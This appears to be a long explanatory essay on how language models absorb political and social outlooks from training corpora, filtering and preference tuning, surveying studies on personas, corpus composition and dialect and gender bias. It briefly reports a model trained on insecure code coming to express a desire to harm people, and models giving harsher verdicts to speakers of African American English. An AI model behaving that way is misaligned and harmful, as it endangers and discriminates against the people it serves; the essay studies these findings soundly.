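The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. At the optimum, moving a little more probability to a better-rewarded reply would add exactly as much penalty as reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced training directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward program, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same formula for its optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the replies with the highest reward.

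If the reward for "yes" exceeds the reward for "no" by β × ln 4, the odds of "yes" become four times as high, because exp(ln 4) is 4. The split changes from 64:36 to 256:36, which raises "yes" from 64% to about 88%. If raters preferred "no" by the same margin, the split would become 64:144, and "yes" would fall to about 31%. So preference tuning can either exaggerate or reverse a majority in the corpus.

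Training on human ratings often makes already probable replies even more probable. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters tended to favour replies to which base models had assigned higher probability, even among equally correct replies. If the reward were β times the logarithm of the old probability, the formula would square each probability, just as a temperature of 0.5 does. Raters' mild preference for familiar text therefore works like a lower temperature, except that users can't simply switch it off.

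The effect is easy to see in a finished chatbot. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to choose among five options so that half its choices would be the first and half the last. It chose the same one of those two in all 200 separate calls. On similar tasks, it stated the right percentages almost exactly when asked to describe the distribution. For some targets, one option was so much more likely than the other that restoring a 70:30 split would have required a temperature near 17, while OpenAI allows at most 2. In the five-option task, GPT-4o sampled badly, but it always chose one of the target distribution's two modes and never the middle option, which was the mean.

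### Which author is writing?

The rent control example assumed that all 100 passages had the same context. In practice, earlier text contains clues about who is writing, and those clues help predict the next word. If the corpus contains several kinds of author, the ideal prediction is:

P(next word | text so far) = sum over authors of P(author | text so far) × P(next word | author, text so far)

Suppose half the writers are tenants' campaigners and half are landlords, and 90% of the campaigners but only 10% of the landlords support rent control. If nothing is known about the author of a text, the probability that they support it is 50%. If the text so far includes the phrase "my rental property", which is four times as common among the landlords, the probability that the author is a landlord rises to 80%, and the probability of support falls to 26%. *R$^2$A* (2026) similarly divides a model's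 output into selecting a persona from the prompt and acting out that persona.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested whether a network would learn to distinguish between the writers of its training text. The text was a made-up encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each by one of three equally common types of author. A-types believed one set of statements, B-types believed a different set, and O-types believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on the articles without labeling their authors, then sampled new ones. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type, and 36% only with an O-type. If the network had blended its authors, nearly every article would have mixed the two sets of beliefs. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal numbers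 with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set those numbers to typical A-type values, 89% of the output was A-type.

Real authors are much harder to tell apart, but changing the apparent author also changes a real model's answers. Andreas describes a test of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that included truthful sample answers attributed to a careful "Professor Smith", and below 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither of the last two prompts gave away any answers to the test. A model that only repeated the most common answer on the web would have scored about the same with both.

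Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who hasn't settled on a character. In their example, a game of 20 questions, a human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that has only the visible conversation to go on generates answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits those answers equally well. They argue that a base model similarly keeps many possible characters open at once, and that each new sentence rules some of them out.

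### A model that can write as anyone

One objection to calling a model ideological is that the same model can write as a landlord, a tenant, a libertarian or a Maoist, so none of their views seems to be its own. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". Andreas similarly argues that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote the corpus, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief on any particular question.

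The usual reply is that people rarely ask a model to write as a landlord or a Maoist. Someone who wants a wedding toast or a summary of the news usually names no author, so the model writes in a default voice. Even *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), a later defence of the role-play view, allows that the default character may be something like a helpful assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) adds that a model's distribution over characters "is not uniform". A model that can write for any party can still have a recognisable style, which shows most when the user gives no instructions about voice.

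Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain where the default comes from. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. In one experiment they cite, a model trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people. A person who slips security holes into someone's code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so the training made a malicious character more probable. This broader change didn't appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.

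If this account is right, an Assistant could pick up political views that nobody trained it to express. Converse argued that people acquire beliefs in packages, and a developer who trains a model to write like a tactful, well-educated professional may also get the opinions that usually accompany that manner in the corpus. The insecure-code experiment doesn't test this inference, but *Story Imprinting* (2026) makes it more plausible. It found that when models were trained on third-person stories about human characters, the characters' traits could transfer to the assistant, even though the stories gave no direct evidence about the assistant.

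The default also seems to draw on material already in the base model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares a model's internal activity when it plays the Assistant with its activity when it plays other characters, and finds a direction that separates them. Marks and colleagues report that the same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, got a base model to sound like an assistant without further training. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B the start of a metaphor about time, it compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the metaphor, 87% of the continuations compared time to a river.

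It is less clear that the Assistant is only a role that leaves the rest of the model neutral. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless dice puzzle if a coin landed heads, or the task of helping to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue the user's words. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability, so post-training had changed how the model wrote the user's words. But when the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. They don't think such observations settle how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant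 character explains.

The objection succeeds against the claim that a base model as a whole has a single ideology. It is much weaker against the same claim about a finished chatbot, because post-training has given the chatbot a default voice.

### Where "average" still fits

A model has to reuse the same internal numbers for many different texts. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a model with k adjustable numbers and a vocabulary of w tokens can match arbitrary next-token distributions exactly for at most k/(w − 1) contexts. With 70 billion numbers and 100,000 tokens, that is about 700,000 contexts, while a large corpus contains trillions. The model therefore has to pool what it learns from similar contexts, which it can do because language is regular. As a result, text about rents in Berlin can affect its predictions about rents in Lisbon. This pooling is close to averaging,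 but it averages patterns across contexts and doesn't replace two opposed positions with the one between them.

Pooling matters most where data are scarce. If a corpus contains two essays about water policy in a small country and thousands about water policy elsewhere, a prediction about the small country will depend heavily on the thousands. The generic Srinagar that ChatGPT produced for Zuckerman's colleague may be an example. In the extreme case, where a model can't use context at all, *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* shows that the best it can do is match the overall frequencies of tokens in the corpus. The less a model can learn from a particular context, the closer its output comes to a general average.

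A language model may not weigh its sources evenly. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, studied recommendation systems built on the transformer, the design that most language models also use. They proved that a transformer can magnify small differences in popularity even when training has worked correctly. Their proof concerns lists of products and songs, so it gives a reason to check whether language models do the same with opinions but doesn't show that they do.

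The default voice of a chatbot may be a composite too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues that post-training shapes an assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas, and that the assistant inherits their values. The authors worry that this produces a patchwork with values nobody intended. A patchwork differs from an average because post-training favours some fragments over others, and contradictory fragments can coexist without blending into a middle position.

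"Average" is most accurate for a base model whose prompt gives no clue about the author. The formula for mixing authors is then a weighted average of probabilities. In the example with the landlords and tenants, "yes" and "no" each get a 50% chance, but a sampler still produces a definite "yes" or "no". The weights depend on how much text each kind of author contributed in similar contexts. A tenant who never wrote anything has no weight, and someone who posted 10,000 comments about rent has roughly 10,000 times the weight of someone who posted one.

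## Whose writing is in the training text, and what is filtered out?

Zuckerman's blog supplied about 400,000 tokens to C4, a widely used corpus of 156 billion tokens that Google researchers built from a 2019 crawl of the web. An equal share for everyone alive in 2019 would be about 20 tokens each, so Zuckerman has roughly 20,000 times that. Yet his blog ranks 42,458th among C4's sources. Global Voices, the site for bloggers outside the rich world that he has helped to lead for two decades, ranks 876th, and Wikipedia ranks second.

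How much a person's writing contributes to the training text depends on how much they write, whether a crawler (a program that collects web pages) finds it, whether a series of filters keeps it, and how often the developer uses it in training. The best-known argument about this process, from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), is that every step, from joining an online forum to the final filtering, favours people who are likely to hold hegemonic views. Audits published since then support much of this argument, but not all of it.

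### Who writes, and what the crawler finds

Bender and colleagues note that internet users are younger and more often from developed countries than people in general, and that users of the most popular sites are a narrower group still. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. Harassment also drives some people away. Bender and colleagues cite cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent the threats. The survey figures are old and cover only two websites.

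For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites. Three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations, many of them businesses. The individuals most often described themselves in roles such as artist, designer, writer or photographer. Much of the web is therefore product descriptions and company news, which express few political opinions.

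Crawlers find pages largely by following links, so Bender and colleagues expect them to miss communities that few others link to, such as older people who blog about age discrimination. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, the archive behind most open corpora. In August 2026 the least-linked 99% of sites supplied about 70% of the pages. These sites included a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. The crawl does include obscure sites, but a sample of it can't show how many the crawler never found. Heavily linked sites still supplied far more pages each, with the top 0.001% of sites accounting for 2.7% of the pages.

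About 36% of the pages were only in English, 25% mixed English with a second language, and 37% contained no English. Developers often increase the share of English further. C4 keeps only English pages, and about 93% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was in English.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of pages from C4, a collection of English-language web text. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, since a business in Lagos may rent space on an American server. Lucy and colleagues instead located websites by the places named on their "about" pages, and India ranked third, behind the United States and Britain.

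### From 252 billion documents to 3 billion

Few companies publish their filtering in detail. The fullest recent account is *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They removed spam, adult sites, very short or repetitive pages and anything a program didn't classify as English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, and the final training mix drew on 3.15 billion, about one in 80 of the original documents. The share of distinct writing removed was much smaller, because the crawler had saved many pages repeatedly.

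After deduplication, a press release that 500 websites reprinted counts about as much as a blog post that nobody shared. Governments, news agencies and large companies are best able to get the same words onto hundreds of sites, so this step should reduce their weight, contrary to the claim that every step favours the powerful. The frequencies a model learns also differ from those a reader would meet on the web.

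Some developers put part of the repetition back after removing duplicates. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, treats copying as a rough sign of quality. The developers gave documents with two to five copies a weight of 3, and those with more than 1,000 copies a weight of 10. A statement that appeared on 2,000 sites would count ten times as much as a page that appeared once. It would count 2,000 times as much if every copy were kept, and the same if only one were.

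### What a list of banned words removes

C4's builders discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. The list was first made to keep a search engine from suggesting obscenities. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this step and found that the list had removed about 30 million documents. In a sample of 100,000 of these, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and other groups dealt with medicine, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. When the researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual.

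They also used a program trained on tweets to guess each page's dialect. By its labels, the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English.

These dialect figures depend on a program that often mislabels pages as African American English, so 42% is not a reliable estimate of how much African American writing the list removed. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, had three native speakers of the dialect read C4 pages that the program had assigned to it. Even among pages that the program gave a probability of at least 90%, the readers found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The direction of the finding is better supported. A separate program detects grammatical constructions, such as "he be driving", and all of them were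 rarer after the list was applied.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English. However, they chose the test pages with the same unreliable program, so this result needs the same caution. In C4, which had already been filtered, the readers thought about half of the texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some came from companies' social media accounts, including one that urged customers to "ball out" by clicking a link. So some of what looks like a group's dialect in a corpus can be other people's imitation of it.

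### What counts as good writing

Many developers also score pages with a quality filter, a program trained to tell examples of good text from ordinary web text. For GPT-3, the good examples were books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers are useful for comparison because they all serve roughly the same purpose, and census and school records describe the community each one comes from.

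Newspapers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but the individual effects were modest. With other factors held constant, doubling local home values raised the average score by about one percentage point, and a completely urban county scored about seven points above a completely rural one. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools. Public schools scored slightly higher than private ones, so the scores didn't simply track privilege.

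Subject and style mattered more. In a separate analysis of opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points above articles about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points. The filter did not distinguish between reliable and unreliable news sites. It seems to have learned what newspaper prose sounds like, so students who already wrote that way scored well.

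Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on their 10.3 million websites, and the results don't fully support either side of the argument. Pages by people in less prestigious jobs scored a little lower, as Bender and colleagues would predict. Language filters also disproportionately removed pages from Asia. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because it misclassified product names and place names as another language. But the filters generally kept more pages by individuals than by organisations, and a country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores.

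The filter modelled on GPT-3's ranked 38% of news correspondents' pages in its top tenth and 33% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. Estate agents' pages also ranked low. Neither inspectors nor estate agents are marginalised in American society, but they write advertisements, and the filter ranks journalism higher.

Newer filters select for different kinds of text. Olmo 3's filter used simple explanations from a Reddit forum and several collections of chatbot conversations as its examples of good text. The choice of examples can have a large effect on what is kept. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web text for the previous model, OLMo 2, was the 10% of an already cleaned collection that a filter scored highest.

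### How often the model reads each source

After filtering, developers decide how much of each source to use and whether to repeat any of it. For Olmo 3, the change from the cleaned pool to the final mix looked like this:

| Source | Tokens in the pool (billions) | Tokens in the mix (billions) | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% |
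| Computer code | 137 | 409 | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers with formulas | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.04% |

GPT-3's training mix was 3% Wikipedia and 22% pages linked from Reddit. Critics who describe models as products of Wikipedia and Reddit are thinking of corpora like that one. In Olmo 3's mix, by contrast, academic papers outweigh Wikipedia by more than 300 to 1, though both sites still have influence through links and through the examples of good writing that filters use.

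The developers chose these proportions by training many tiny models on different mixes, testing them on tasks such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and calculating which mix should score best. They did not choose the proportions to represent anyone. They used the same procedure to set the balance between 24 subjects on the web, one of which is politics, so the amount of political writing in the model's training text depended partly on which mix helped small models do well on these tests.

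Changing how much text comes from each source can also change the attitudes expressed in a corpus. Dodge and colleagues counted words with positive and negative associations in paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. Across C4, 73.2% of these words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in C4's *New York Times* articles and zero in its Al Jazeera articles. The researchers compared the articles themselves, although Zuckerman describes the study as comparing models trained on each outlet's text. No one had yet shown that training a model on more Al Jazeera articles would close the gap in the model.

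### Text by earlier models

C4 already contained machine-made text in 2019. Its largest source was Google's patent site, which includes machine translations of foreign patents. Visokay and colleagues estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of pages in Common Crawl contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. They combined two detection programs and corrected for detection errors, using older pages to estimate how often the programs wrongly flag human writing.

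AI text appeared on 33% of English-only pages but 17% of pages without English, and on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites but 11.6% of pages from the most-linked. The figure was about 6% for both government and university sites. Sites run by people such as rabbit breeders and dog walkers are the part of the crawl closest to ordinary people's writing, and AI text is spreading fastest there. Some of these people may only be using a chatbot to tidy up their own words, but the estimate counts that as AI text too.

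How much of this text reaches a new model depends on the filters. Olmo 3's crawl ended in December 2024, before much of the growth. A filter trained on chatbot conversations might well score pages higher if they read like a chatbot's answers, though this would need testing. Some developers also add synthetic text on purpose. In *Limite 1B* (2026), the report on a small mathematical model, machine rewrites make up about 40% of the filtered web pages. A rewrite can keep an author's facts while replacing the author's phrasing with a model's. If developers of general-purpose models rewrite political articles this way, the articles might keep their stance but lose the wording that showed whether a tenant or a landlord wrote them.

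These figures support the first half of the feedback loop that Zuckerman fears, but they don't show whether the original writers' outlook is becoming more entrenched.

### Dominant in which sense?

Bender and colleagues infer what the writers think from who they are. They are mostly right about who the writers are. The people whose writing ends up in a large corpus are richer, better educated, more Western and more likely to write in English than the world's population. Their phrase "at each step" is too strong, given the effects of deduplication and of filters that favour writing by individuals over writing by organisations.

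"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" offers weaker evidence for its conclusion that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training text than in the population. It cites evidence that such material is present, including 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data, but it doesn't compare the amount with how common these views are among the public, which it would need to do to show over-representation. C4's list of banned words includes "swastika" and "white power", so that filter removes some white supremacist text, along with some text that criticises it. When researchers count political documents in web corpora, they tend to find more left-leaning than right-leaning ones.

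The school newspapers show how a corpus can favour both privileged people and the left. Scores rose with home values and college degrees, but among the main local characteristics they correlated most strongly with politics, with newspapers scoring lower the more Republican their county's vote was in 2016. This correlation doesn't control for anything else, and it concerns a county's voters, not the opinions in the articles. Still, educated city-dwellers in the United States are often both well-off and Democratic, so a filter that scores their prose highly will tend to favour both the well-off and Democrats.

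"Dominant" can therefore describe the writers' social position, and in that sense the critics are right about the corpus. It can also describe the most common side in a partisan dispute, and the left may be that side in the documents even when it loses elections. In Gramsci's sense, a dominant outlook depends on what the writers take for granted in their articles, so neither their incomes nor a count of left-wing articles can establish whether a corpus has one.

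A training corpus is a weighted sample of writing, not of people or opinions, so its average is unlike the result of an opinion poll. Most people wrote none of the text, those who did wrote far more about some of their views than others, and many pages express no view at all. A pollster also knows which population the sample should represent and can give more weight to groups that rarely answer, whereas the builders of a corpus usually don't know who wrote a page and weight it by how useful the text is for training.

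## How can word patterns carry a social outlook that no sentence states?

A product description or a school football report expresses no political view, but its author has still chosen which words to put together. A model learns those choices because they help it predict the next word. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* reports that, in a corpus of more than 630 billion English words, writers use "person" and "people" more like words for men than words for women. Few of these writers would say that men are more truly people, and the pattern only becomes visible when someone counts how the words are used.

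### Learning a word from its neighbours

Many linguists hold that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings, which is called the distributional hypothesis. Word embeddings apply this idea by giving each word a vector (a list of numbers), with similar vectors for words that appear in similar contexts. Language models also first turn each token into a vector, then adjust it to fit the surrounding text.

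Suppose a program counts only how often each word appears near "gift" and near "spray". It finds "lovely" five times near "gift" and never near "spray", and "nasty" five times near "spray" and never near "gift". It also counts two flowers and two insects:

| Word | Near "gift" | Near "spray" | Similarity to "lovely" | Similarity to "nasty" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tulip | 12 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.38 | +0.54 |
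| rose | 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| moth | 3 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| wasp | 5 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.92 | −0.54 |

The similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For "tulip" and "lovely", it is (12 × 5 + 5 × 0) / (13 × 5), or 0.92, where 13 and 5 are the lengths of the two vectors. Each word's score is its similarity to "lovely" minus its similarity to "nasty". The flowers average +0.37 and the insects −0.37, a gap of 0.74. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.41, gives an effect size of about 1.8.

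The program connected "tulip" with "lovely" because both appear near "gift", although it never counted the two words together. The association can therefore exist even if no author ever called a tulip lovely. Real embeddings compress counts for a huge vocabulary into a few hundred numbers per word, which lets them capture longer chains of this kind. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, gives the example of "Les Miserables" and "Thermopylae". The two rarely occur together, but both often occur with "outnumbered".

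### The same associations as people

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used this kind of score to look for human prejudices in web text. They compared it with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into paired categories and tend to be faster when the pairing feels natural to them. The embedding came from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl. Its associations ran in the same direction as people's in every case they tried, including these:

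| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, more than insects, with pleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names, more than African American names, with pleasant words | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names, more than female names, with career rather than family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Science, more than the arts, with male words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Young people's names, more than old people's, with pleasant words | 1.42 | 1.21 |

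The two columns are not on the same scale, because one measures variation among people and the other measures variation among words. The scores are also relative, so in the invented example tulips would score 0.34 higher than roses even though both lean towards "lovely". *ML-EAT* (2024) found the same pattern in the age result, where old people's names were also closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones.

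*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) raises another objection, arguing that the test mixes explicit and implicit bias. Some web pages openly insult African Americans, and those pages affect the vectors too. The test therefore shows that the corpus contains an association, but not how much of it comes from writers who never meant to express it.

Embeddings also record facts. Across 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly the embedding associated an occupation with women and the percentage of its American workers who were women. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg and colleagues (2018) trained embeddings on a century of text and compared them with US census data. Changes in the associations closely followed changes in the population and in who did which jobs. The vector for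 "nurse" may therefore be associated with women because writers hold a stereotype, because most nurses are women, or for both reasons, and we can't tell which from the vector alone.

The associations don't necessarily fade as countries modernise. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* bases the finding in its title on the same test, applied to 82 language editions of Wikipedia and to Common Crawl text in 75 languages. An English-heavy corpus could therefore contain stronger gender stereotypes than one drawn evenly from the world's languages.

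### Favourable statements, unfavourable judgements

A chatbot can make prejudiced judgments about people without stating any prejudice. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with tweets in African American English and in standard American English. In one pair, the first version began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the second began "I am so happy". The researchers placed each tweet in a prompt that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities of adjectives that might follow.

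When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only favourable adjectives, such as "brilliant". When dialect was the only clue to a speaker's race, the adjectives the models most strongly associated with the speaker were all unfavourable, such as "lazy". Across the models tested, the associations with the dialect most closely matched the stereotypes that Americans reported in a 1933 study, and least closely matched those from 2012. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that the models weren't simply responding negatively to any departure from standard English.

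The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% of cases with standard English. No court works like this, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of the harm it would do.

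Hofmann and colleagues think the two results differ because developers know to look for open racism. Developers filter it from the corpus and train against it, but common sets of human ratings contained no examples that taught a model to treat the two dialects equally. On a scale from −2 to +2, the favourability of adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. For speakers of the dialect, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, but it is consistent with the idea that post-training can change what a model outputs about a group while leaving its other associations in place.

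Newer models show the same bias. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of texts. On average, the models answered "yes" 77 percentage points less often for African American English when asked whether the tone was professional, and about 30 points less often when asked whether the writer was hireable. All 19 models showed both gaps. They also rated the dialect texts as angrier, by 15 points on average, and 16 rated the writers as less intelligent.

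The largest gap, in how professional the tone seems, is the easiest to excuse, because someone can call "ain't" unprofessional without thinking less of the speaker. Convention can't explain why the same message should sound angrier or its writer less intelligent. Törnberg made the dialect versions by applying grammatical features from a list, so they may contain more of these features than ordinary writing does. Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of such features strengthens the stereotypes.

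In a second experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in short biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 points for Black names and 8 for Arab names. Yet 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers have over-corrected for the form of discrimination that auditors check most often. An employer who tested a hiring tool only by swapping names could therefore conclude that it favoured minority applicants and miss the penalty for dialect.

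The measured bias also depends on how a test presents the texts. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate matching tweets in two dialects on 12 traits. The gaps in ratings generally grew when a model received both versions together, as it might when ranking job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. Training Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions the same scores narrowed the gap on some traits and widened it on others.

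Labelling the dialects often made the side-by-side bias worse. Kondapally and colleagues see this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues' earlier finding that models are more favourable when the subject is explicit. But the earlier study named a racial group, not a dialect, and a model could easily praise African Americans while giving low ratings to writing labelled as African American English.

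### What counts as correct English

People also have ideologies about language itself, meaning beliefs about which usage is correct, natural or articulate. In *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024), Watson, Lee and colleagues studied gender-neutral English in nine models, the newest being Llama 3.1. They measured how much probability each model gave to "congressperson" rather than "congressman" or "congresswoman", and to "they" rather than "he" or "she" when referring to one person. They told the models to use language that was "correct" or "natural", or to sound "progressive" or "conservative", and compared the results.

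Suppose a model gives "they" a probability of 4% when told to sound conservative, 14% when told to sound progressive and 6% when told to be correct. Its correct English is closer to its conservative English. Watson and colleagues found this pattern for "they", after excluding two models that didn't distinguish the political prompts as expected. Results for job titles were mixed, perhaps because words like "congressperson" are more widely accepted. The researchers then replaced the political labels with values, such as being inclusive or following tradition. "Correct" usage was closer to the traditional side in almost every case, for both job titles and pronouns.

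Much of this result probably comes from the models having learned that "he" and "she" are more common, but that doesn't make it politically neutral. If a chatbot changes "they" to "he" in a student's essay and calls the change grammar, it presents one side of a dispute as a rule of English. This is close to what Gramsci meant by common sense, and it can happen without the model having any opinion about gender.

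The models were also inconsistent. The GPT and Llama models often used more gender-neutral forms when prompts drew attention to word choice. A chatbot might therefore recommend inclusive language when asked about it but use less of it in an ordinary paragraph.

A single system could score left of centre on political questionnaires, as chatbots mostly do, and still lean the other way on the dialect and pronoun tests. A questionnaire records the stances a model gives when asked for them, whereas the dialect and pronoun tests record what it treats as normal when the question seems to be about something else. A developer could therefore move a model's stated stances a long way to the left without changing what it treats as normal. The results here don't show one system leaning both ways, because they come from different models, and several of Watson's had no post-training.

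### GPT-3's American accent

A model's learned assumptions about what is normal can also alter a text it is asked to summarise. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, report tests from 2021 in which they asked an early base version of GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. Its summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. Simone de Beauvoir's feminist criticism became dating advice that assumed fixed differences between men and women.

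The gun and immigration examples resemble positions on the American right, unlike most questionnaire results for later chatbots. GPT-3 had little post-training, so the examples suggest the influence of its training corpus, which was overwhelmingly English and drew heavily on American sources. They are weak evidence of how often such changes happened, because the study was exploratory and interpreted selected outputs. Nobody can repeat the study because the original model no longer exists, and Johnson and colleagues present it as a historical record.

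Some of the changes may also have a less political explanation. A base model continues documents, and a passage about women and men might lead it to write like an advice column whether or not American values are involved. Documents from the United Nations and UNESCO kept their values better. Johnson and colleagues suggest that wording negotiated between many countries is less prone to this drift, but such wording is also formal and repetitive, which may make it easier to continue in the same style.

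### Is harmful bias inevitable?

Narayanan announced the work on word associations in 2016 in Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, writing that AI trained on language "will inevitably imbibe these biases". The word "necessarily" was also in the draft's title, but not in the published one. Resnik has since made the fullest argument that such biases are inevitable.

He starts from the purpose of a language model, which is to match the probabilities of human writing as closely as possible. He argues that to do this well, the model has to capture much of what lies behind the writing, including people's knowledge and prejudices. He then compares three statements about nurses.

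Resnik claims that a language model has no basis for telling apart three facts about nurses, because in the corpus all of them are just patterns of words. The first is that nurses work in healthcare, which is part of what the word means. The second is that they tend to wear blue at work, which could have been otherwise, and using it to guess who is a nurse does no harm. The third is that most nurses would wear a dress to a formal party. This is also statistically true, but social convention makes it wrong to assume at the party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.

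He doubts that human feedback can repair this. Raters are few, their instructions are vague and norms change. The training also penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point, which holds its useful knowledge, so developers can't push hard against the prejudices without risking that knowledge. He compares the effort to squeezing a balloon in one place and making it bulge in another. Törnberg's results look much like that, since the bias on names and hiring was reversed but the bias on dialect remained.

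The argument's weakest step is the claim that word patterns can't separate the three statements. People write "male nurse" without explanation, but they would have to explain "a nurse who has never worked in healthcare". They also warn each other against assuming that a nurse is a woman, but not against assuming that a nurse works in healthcare. A model has to learn such differences to predict these sentences well, so the corpus contains evidence about meaning and even about convention. Resnik concedes that he has no proof that models fail to learn the distinctions. He replies that correct answers wouldn't show that models have learned them, since a model can answer well when asked directly and still be biased elsewhere, as happened in the dialect experiments.

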